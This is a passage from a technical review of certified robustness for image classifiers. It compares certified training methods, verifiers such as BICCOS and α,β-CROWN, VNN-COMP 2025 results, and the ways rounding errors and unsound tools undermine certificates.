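| | CC-Dist | Melis and colleagues | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% | 10.17 |
| | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% | 3.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | De Palma | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% | 1.17 |
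| | CC-Dist | De Palma | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35 |
| | CC-Dist | Melis and colleagues | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% | 1.14 |
| | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% | 0.86 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | De Palma | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% | 3.55 |
| | CC-Dist | De Palma | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% | 4.69 |
| | CC-Dist | Melis and colleagues | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% | 9.09 |
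| | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% | 3.00 |

In De Palma's results, using a teacher improves all three of the student's accuracies on every dataset, although the gains in empirical and certified accuracy at 8/255 are within experimental uncertainty. The student's certified accuracy is far above the teacher's. De Palma's verifier certified 64.4% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 for one student and 1.2% for its teacher.

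Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT improves certified accuracy by up to 5.40 points over their own rerun of CC-Dist. Its advantage over De Palma's published average is only 0.77 points. The rerun used AD-CERT's hyperparameters (settings such as the weight on the IBP loss) and a different teacher, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might help CC-Dist.

### Retuning the older methods

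Certified training results depend heavily on tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that reporting a single result per method is misleading, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They ran an automated search of 300 trials for each method and benchmark, and kept the settings that no other setting beat on both measures.

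The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The earlier figures come from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that also tuned the methods. CROWN-IBP bounds the hidden layers with IBP and the output with CROWN, and MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the adversarial and IBP losses.

| Method | CTBench: clean / certified | Retuned: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
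| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |

CROWN-IBP beats IBP on both measures here, so training on looser bounds isn't always better. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, the best settings for CROWN-IBP gave the CROWN bounds almost no weight by the end of training, and CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy was slightly below IBP's.

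The gains from teachers also look smaller when compared with the retuned methods. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP reached 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy without a teacher, while AD-CERT's best published result is 40.06% clean and 28.19% certified. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, another SABR setting reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, very close to CC-Dist's result.

This comparison isn't entirely fair, because Kaulen and colleagues picked their settings from many single training runs, while De Palma averaged six. They also tuned on the test set, as is common in this field. When they tuned on separate validation images at 2/255, every method did worse, so published accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

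Most of their results don't include empirical accuracy, so those results don't show how the gap changed. The exception is a check in which they retrained networks with published settings and certified them with CROWN alone. At 2/255, MTL-IBP had an empirical accuracy of 68.76% and a certified accuracy of 50.09%, compared with 57.50% and 53.21% for IBP.

### Two ways a gap can shrink

In that check, the gap is 4.3 points for IBP and 18.7 points for MTL-IBP. Of the 14.4-point difference, 3.1 points come from IBP's higher certified accuracy and 11.3 from its lower empirical accuracy.

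The gap is empirical accuracy minus certified accuracy, so training can shrink it by raising certified accuracy or by lowering empirical accuracy. In the extreme case, a CIFAR-10 classifier that always answers "frog" has no gap. It is right on 10% of the test images, and a verifier can easily prove that no attack can change its answer.

| Comparison | Clean | Empirical | Certified | Gap (points) |
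|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding consistency training to the ReLU stability loss, MNIST, ε = 0.3 (Liu and colleagues) | 99.2 → 96.4% | 91.8 → 87.5% | 3.9 → 79.0% | 87.9 → 8.5 |
| Adding consistency training to adversarial training, same architecture and ε (Liu and colleagues) | 98.3 → 92.6% | 80.0 → 58.4% | 8.2 → 7.6% | 71.8 → 50.8 |
| From teacher to AD-CERT student, MNIST, ε = 0.3 (Melis and colleagues) | 99.4 → 98.9% | 93.8 → 94.6% | about 0 → 94.0% | about 94 → 0.7 |
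| From MTL-IBP to IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255, CROWN only (Kaulen and colleagues) | 80.0 → 67.4% | 68.8 → 57.5% | 50.1 → 53.2% | 18.7 → 4.3 |
| From CC-IBP to CC-Dist, CIFAR-10, 2/255 (De Palma) | 79.8 → 81.6% | 69.0 → 70.6% | 63.5 → 64.4% | 5.5 → 6.2 |

The AD-CERT student shows the clearest improvement, with higher empirical and certified accuracy than its teacher. However, the teacher's certified accuracy is uncertain because Melis and colleagues tried to verify only ten images, and the verifier certified none of them within 1,000 seconds. CC-Dist improves all three accuracies but widens the gap, because empirical accuracy rises more than certified accuracy.

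Adding consistency training to adversarial training has the opposite effect. The gap falls by 21 points, or 29%, and the share of unstable neurons falls from 62.8% to 23.3%. But the verifier certifies slightly fewer images, and the network makes more mistakes with and without an attack.

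## How much of the gap is closed on different architectures

In most of the training comparisons above, the network changed along with the gap. To measure how much a better verifier narrows the gap, we have to compare verifiers on the same network and images, with the same ε.

### Seven networks and six verifiers

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduced BICCOS, which infers cuts from finished cases. The paper made such a comparison on seven convolutional networks, one for MNIST at ε = 0.3 and six for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

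PRIMA puts joint constraints on groups of neurons but doesn't branch, while MN-BaB combines such constraints with branch and bound. Venus2 uses a mixed-integer solver and dependencies between neurons' states. GCP-CROWN adds cuts from a mixed-integer solver to β-CROWN, and BICCOS generates its own cuts. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with the empirical robust accuracy as the upper limit. A dash means there is no result for that network.

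| Network | PRIMA | MN-BaB | Venus2 | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 44.5 | – | 35.5 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 41.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 47.5 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 37.5 | 35.0 | 33.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
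| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 38.0 | – | – | 47.5 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 53.5 | – | – | 56.0 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 63.5 |

The letters A and B stand for two architectures, and the rest of each name describes the training. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 test images per network.

β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS had 200 seconds per image on the same machine, and MN-BaB had 600 seconds. Zhou and colleagues took the figures for PRIMA and Venus2 from an earlier paper, so those two columns also reflect different conditions.

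The next table shows how much of PRIMA's remaining gap each of the other verifiers closes. A negative value means the verifier certified fewer images than PRIMA. The last row sums the gaps of all seven networks.

| Network | Gap with PRIMA (points) | MN-BaB | Venus2 | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Gap left by BICCOS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 32.0 | – | −28% | 83% | 81% | 97% | 1.0 |
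| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 8.5 | 12% | 71% | 47% | 82% | 88% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 4.5 | 22% | 56% | 33% | 67% | 78% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 15.5 | −16% | −26% | 32% | 65% | 71% | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 9.0 | 6% | 6% | 28% | 67% | 83% | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 27.0 | – | – | 35% | 41% | 61% | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 10.0 | – | – | 25% | 50% | 85% | 1.5 |
| All seven | 106.5 | – | – | 48% | 64% | 80% | 21.0 |

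β-CROWN and BICCOS ran under the same conditions, so the comparison between them is fairer. BICCOS closes 62% of the combined gap that β-CROWN leaves, and between 40% and 82% on individual networks. These figures rest on few images. On CNN-A-Adv-4, for example, one more certified image would raise the closure relative to PRIMA by 11 percentage points.

Each network was tested on 200 images, so the 21 points that BICCOS leaves correspond to 42 images, half of them from CNN-B-Adv. On the MNIST network, a simpler version of BICCOS, without cuts from the mixed-integer solver, certified 76.5% of the images, which equals the upper limit. If the certificates are sound, there is no gap on this network, and 76.5% is the true robust accuracy on these images. The default version certified 75.5%, presumably because the mixed-integer solver took time away from the search.

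### The 2025 competition

The seven networks are all convolutional and fairly small. For other architectures, the broadest source is Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eight teams entered and one withdrew during the evaluation. The others ran their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, using cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. (The 2025 figures are probably not the latest, because Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced that the next results would follow in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July.)

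α,β-CROWN, which now includes both BICCOS and the clipping method described earlier, won the competition. It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular queries, or 95%. This percentage says little about image classifiers, since 1,080 of the queries concern sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. Of the 124 queries that α,β-CROWN left unsettled, 123 come from three image benchmarks: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and CORA.

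The table gives its results on benchmarks with different architectures.

| Benchmark | Architecture | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA | fully connected | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| MetaRoom | convolutional | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
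| VGGNet16 | convolutional | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | convolutional, binarised | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| ViT | transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

The share of settled queries is a poor measure of robustness because a query can be settled by either a proof or a counterexample. α,β-CROWN settled 96% of the traffic-sign queries, all with counterexamples, and 62.5% of the transformer queries, all with proofs. The benchmark authors also chose the queries, often leaving out easy ones, so these shares are not certified accuracies.

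### Fully connected networks

Several tools can settle every query on a fully connected network if few inputs vary. Three of them did so for the collision-avoidance networks. With only five inputs, a verifier can keep splitting the input region until the bounds on each part are tight enough to settle the query.

The CORA benchmark is harder because the networks take whole images. They have seven layers of 250 neurons and were trained on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. α,β-CROWN disproved 73% of the queries, so the networks were not robust on most of the images at the perturbation sizes tested. It left another 15% unsettled, and a likely cause is the benchmark's short time limits, which are meant to reward fast tools.

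CORA applies three training methods to the same architecture, but Kaulen and colleagues report only the total for all three, so their results don't separate the effect of training from that of architecture.

### Convolutional networks

On convolutional networks, the number of parameters predicts difficulty poorly. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its queries. Some of these queries allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. When few pixels can change, most pre-activations barely change, so few neurons should become unstable.

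MetaRoom tests an even smaller set of changes. Its queries test whether a classifier for indoor objects keeps its answer when the camera moves or turns very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. The 5,376 values in each image all change together with the camera position. The benchmark instead lets each pixel vary separately within its own range, which makes the region larger, but the ranges are narrow enough that verifiers can answer nearly every query.

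BICCOS leaves a gap of 10.5 points between certified and empirical robustness on CNN-B-Adv, where every pixel can change by up to 2/255. This is probably because the relaxations are still too loose and there are too many cases to check within 200 seconds.

Network size affects memory use and running time. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, work out in advance which parts of the bound computation depend only on the architecture, and generate a program specialised for that architecture. Their tool, Scepter, can run DeepPoly on a version of VGG-16 with 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that any of the other DeepPoly implementations completed had about 968,000 neurons.

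The computed bounds may still be too loose to prove anything. Faster computation can nevertheless lead to more proofs when the verifier splits the input region. With 25 seconds per query, Scepter proved 68 properties on which the same splitting procedure timed out when it used an older implementation of the bounds.

### Residual networks

A residual network adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks each have eight such blocks and 17 to 19 convolutional layers. The comparison of six verifiers omits plain CROWN, but for these networks we can estimate how much of the gap is closed relative to it.

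The benchmark excludes every image that plain CROWN could certify. It includes some images with known adversarial examples, to catch unsound verifiers. If we leave out the queries that attacks or verifiers disproved, the remaining images are a sample from the gap that CROWN leaves. A verifier's gap closure is the share of these images that it proves robust.

| Benchmark and test | Queries not disproved | Proved | Gap closure relative to CROWN |
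|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, β-CROWN, tested by Zhou and colleagues | 168 | 119 | 71% |
| CIFAR-100, BICCOS, tested by Zhou and colleagues | 168 | 125 | 74% |
| CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN, competition | 171 | 100 | 58% |
| TinyImageNet, β-CROWN, tested by Zhou and colleagues | 157 | 135 | 86% |
| TinyImageNet, BICCOS, tested by Zhou and colleagues | 157 | 140 | 89% |
| TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN, competition | 162 | 137 | 85% |

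Branch and bound therefore closes most of the gap on these networks, but the newest cutting planes add little. BICCOS, which uses them, closes 12% of the gap that β-CROWN leaves on CIFAR-100 and 23% on TinyImageNet, compared with 62% on the seven smaller networks.

GCP-CROWN doesn't improve on β-CROWN on either benchmark, because its mixed-integer solver never produced a cut. Zhou and colleagues report that the solver couldn't finish even the first linear relaxation within 200 seconds. BICCOS doesn't need that solver, but it derives its cuts from finished cases, and each case takes longer to bound in a larger network. β-CROWN needed an average of about 1,900 cases for the CIFAR-100 queries it proved by branching, compared with 64,000 for CNN-A-Adv on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 queries that need many more cases probably run out of time.

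The competition result for CIFAR-100 is much lower than the one from Zhou and colleagues, and the reason is less clear. The competition machine had a weaker graphics card, but this should have affected TinyImageNet too. The numbers of disproved queries differ, so the two tests may also have used different images.

### Transformers

The two vision transformers in the competition are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation after training. Even so, 75 of the 200 queries remained unsettled at ε = 1/255.

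These queries also come directly from the gap, because the designers removed every image that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and every image for which PGD found an adversarial example with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. They then randomly drew 100 of the remaining images for each network. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200, so it closed about 62.5% of the gap relative to the CROWN-like method, with a standard error of about 3.4 points. PyRAT, which carries correlated ranges called zonotopes through the layers, closed 41.5%, and NeuralSAT, which uses conflict learning, a technique from logic solvers, closed 33.5%.

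Attention is probably the main cause of failure. It multiplies values that all depend on the input and passes them through the softmax function, so a verifier has to relax products and exponentials as well as ReLUs. Splitting a ReLU into its two states makes it exactly linear in each case, but splitting the range of a product only tightens the relaxation. BICCOS cuts don't carry over directly either, because they describe combinations of on and off ReLU states.

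### Separating architecture from other causes

We can't tell from the closure figures whether residual networks or transformers are harder to verify, because the datasets, training methods and perturbation sizes also differ. Such differences can have a large effect. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks both use residual networks with similar numbers of layers, but α,β-CROWN closed 58% of the gap on one and 85% on the other.

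The seven smaller networks allow a better comparison. Changing the architecture from A to B raises the gap left by BICCOS from 1.0 to 10.5 points with Adv training, but only from 1.0 to 1.5 with Adv-4 training. The effect of architecture therefore depends strongly on training, and neither can be measured properly from a single network. Despite its larger gap with Adv training, B has the higher certified accuracy, 54.5% compared with 49.0% for A, because it also withstands more attacks.

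Training matters when the architecture is fixed, too. BICCOS leaves 1.0 point of the gap on CNN-A-Adv and 4.5 points on CNN-A-Mix.

The number of inputs that can vary independently seems to matter more than whether the network contains a transformer. One competition benchmark consists of image generators, some containing vision transformers, joined to networks that judge the generated images. The largest have 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and three tools settled all 21 queries. This is weak evidence at best, because the networks and properties differ from those in the ViT benchmark in many other ways.

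The traffic-sign benchmark tests three images per network, each with changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels. This design could show how the share of proofs falls as the perturbation size ε grows, but α,β-CROWN disproved 43 of the 45 queries and proved none, so we can't tell from these results.

ReluSplitter, another competition benchmark, is designed to change neuron stability without changing what the network computes. For example, suppose a neuron's pre-activation z always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is stable and outputs z. The same value can be written as

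z = ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2.

Both new neurons are unstable, but the altered network gives the same output as the original on every input. Its true robustness is therefore unchanged, and any loss of certified accuracy comes from the verifier. α,β-CROWN left 49 of about 220 queries unsettled, and PyRAT left 143. However, the benchmark mixes altered networks with the originals, and the published totals don't separate them.

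The time limit is probably not the main reason for the differences between the six verifiers. MN-BaB had three times as long as β-CROWN but certified fewer images on all four networks where both ran. BICCOS took an average of between 2 and 18 seconds per verified image, well below the 200-second limit. Doubling the limit would probably add few verified images, although this average excludes images that timed out.

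### Whether verifiers complement each other

A weaker verifier can still raise certified accuracy when used with a stronger one, if it verifies images the stronger one misses. The comparison of six verifiers shows clear signs of this. Venus2 beats β-CROWN by 2 points and 1 point on two CIFAR-10 networks, but loses by 9 points on CNN-A-Mix and by 35.5 points on MNIST.

The two kinds of cuts also complement each other. On the 30 queries of oval22, BICCOS proved 22 with only its own cuts, while GCP-CROWN proved 25 with cuts from the mixed-integer solver. On CNN-B-Adv, this version of BICCOS did better than GCP-CROWN, with 52.0% against 49.0%. The default version of BICCOS, which can use both kinds of cuts and a search over several trees, proved 26 queries on oval22 and reached 54.5% on CNN-B-Adv.

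The 2025 competition gives less reason to combine tools. In one of its two scorings, α,β-CROWN was best or tied for best on all 16 regular benchmarks. But totals can hide differences on individual queries. On MetaRoom, PyRAT proved 95 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 94, so PyRAT proved at least one that α,β-CROWN did not. To measure the gain from a combination, we would need to compare the tools query by query and give the combination the same total time as a single tool.

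### How reliable the upper limit is

The upper limit on provable queries for oval22 is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues put it at 27, while the later paper on clipping gives 29. If both papers used the same 30 queries, 27 is correct, because one valid adversarial example is enough to show that a query can't be proved. Clipping combined with BICCOS cuts proved 27 queries, so in that case it would have closed the gap completely.

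SoundnessBench, another competition benchmark, tests more directly for missed adversarial examples. All 50 of its properties are false, but its designers trained the network so that PGD has difficulty finding the counterexamples. An evaluation that used PGD alone could therefore put the upper limit far too high. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for every property, though its developers also proposed the benchmark. NeuralSAT found counterexamples for 30 properties and wrongly declared 12 proved. CORA, a tool from the same team as the CORA benchmark, found none and wrongly declared 18 proved.

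With such errors, a tool's share of certified images is no longer a lower limit on true robust accuracy.

Whether the competition counted these errors depended on how it handled rounding. The organisers found that rounding could make the same counterexample give different outputs on different hardware, so they scored the competition twice, once requiring an exact violation of the property and once allowing a tolerance of 0.000001. With the tolerance, wrong results rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA. These increases equal the number of false proofs each tool gave on SoundnessBench, 12 for NeuralSAT and 18 for CORA.

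The CIFAR-100 results changed even more. The tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 queries and came first under exact scoring. α,β-CROWN had disproved 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's answers had to be wrong, and the scoring with tolerance penalised exactly 19. NNV's developers describe a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and they presumably used it here. As with PT-LiRPA, NNV's answers don't belong in a count of certified images.

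### Certificates and rounding errors

Rounding can also invalidate a mathematically correct proof. Most verifiers model a network that computes with real numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether this leads to false certificates in practice, using a certifier that bounds how fast the network's scores can change under Euclidean perturbations. The certifier's calculations are exact and formally verified, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

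On ordinarily trained MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Murray found false certificates, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, he searched around every certified test image for another valid image with a different label, and found none. The search can miss examples, but rounding doesn't seem to explain any noticeable part of the gap on these networks.

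An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. This has almost no effect in real arithmetic, but in the standard 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart. An activation of 0.34 would become 1,000,000.3125 after the addition and 0.3125 after subtracting the million. The network's output layer also introduces further errors when it multiplies and adds up these large values.

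The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and for 24 of them Murray found a nearby image with a different label. Similar changes led to 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST (2.5% of the certified images) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%).

A certifier can avoid this by proving a limit on the rounding error and requiring a correspondingly larger margin, which lowers certified accuracy and widens the measured gap. Murray's certifier lost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the error at higher precision recovered most of the loss. GPUPoly, an implementation of DeepPoly that also accounts for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks.

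These results are a good reason to test a network in the number format the deployed system will use, especially if the weights come from someone else. They don't show how often α,β-CROWN or BICCOS issues a false certificate, because the tests used different perturbations and bounds.

### Certificates and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. In a benchmark, the verifier starts from a clean image with a known label, but a deployed system receives an unlabelled image that someone may already have altered. Even a correct certificate then proves only that nearby images get the same label, which could be wrong.

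An attacker may therefore be able to produce an adversarial example that is itself certified. Cullen and colleagues also point out that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search. They add that a guarantee for small pixel changes usually doesn't cover rotations or shifts of the image. They worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences, and describe today's certificates as possibly "more security theater than actual security".

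The first argument is weaker if we know how large an attack can be. Suppose the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, and the system proves that the label is constant throughout the ball of radius ε around the image it receives. The original image lies in that ball, so the attack has not changed the label. The system can establish this without knowing the correct label. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate protects the prediction against such an attacker, but stress that the prediction may have been wrong before the attack.

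An input certified as robust within one radius can still have adversarial examples at a larger radius. For example, an image may be certified against pixel changes of up to 2/255, but an attacker who changes pixels by 4/255 may make the network mislabel it. The defence depends on a realistic limit on the attacker's changes, which a benchmark's choice of ε doesn't provide.

Using certificates in this way also requires more robustness than certified accuracy measures. If an attacker moves an image by ε, the ball of radius ε around the new image can extend up to 2ε from the original. A clean image that is robust only up to ε may therefore lose its certificate after an attack, even though its label stays the same, and the system would have to reject it or accept it without proof. To prevent this, the network must be robust up to 2ε around the clean image, and the verifier must be able to prove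 robustness around every altered version.

Running time is another obstacle. BICCOS averaged 2 to 18 seconds per verified image on a powerful graphics card, for networks much smaller than most deployed classifiers. That is fast enough to test a network before release, but too slow to check every frame from a camera.
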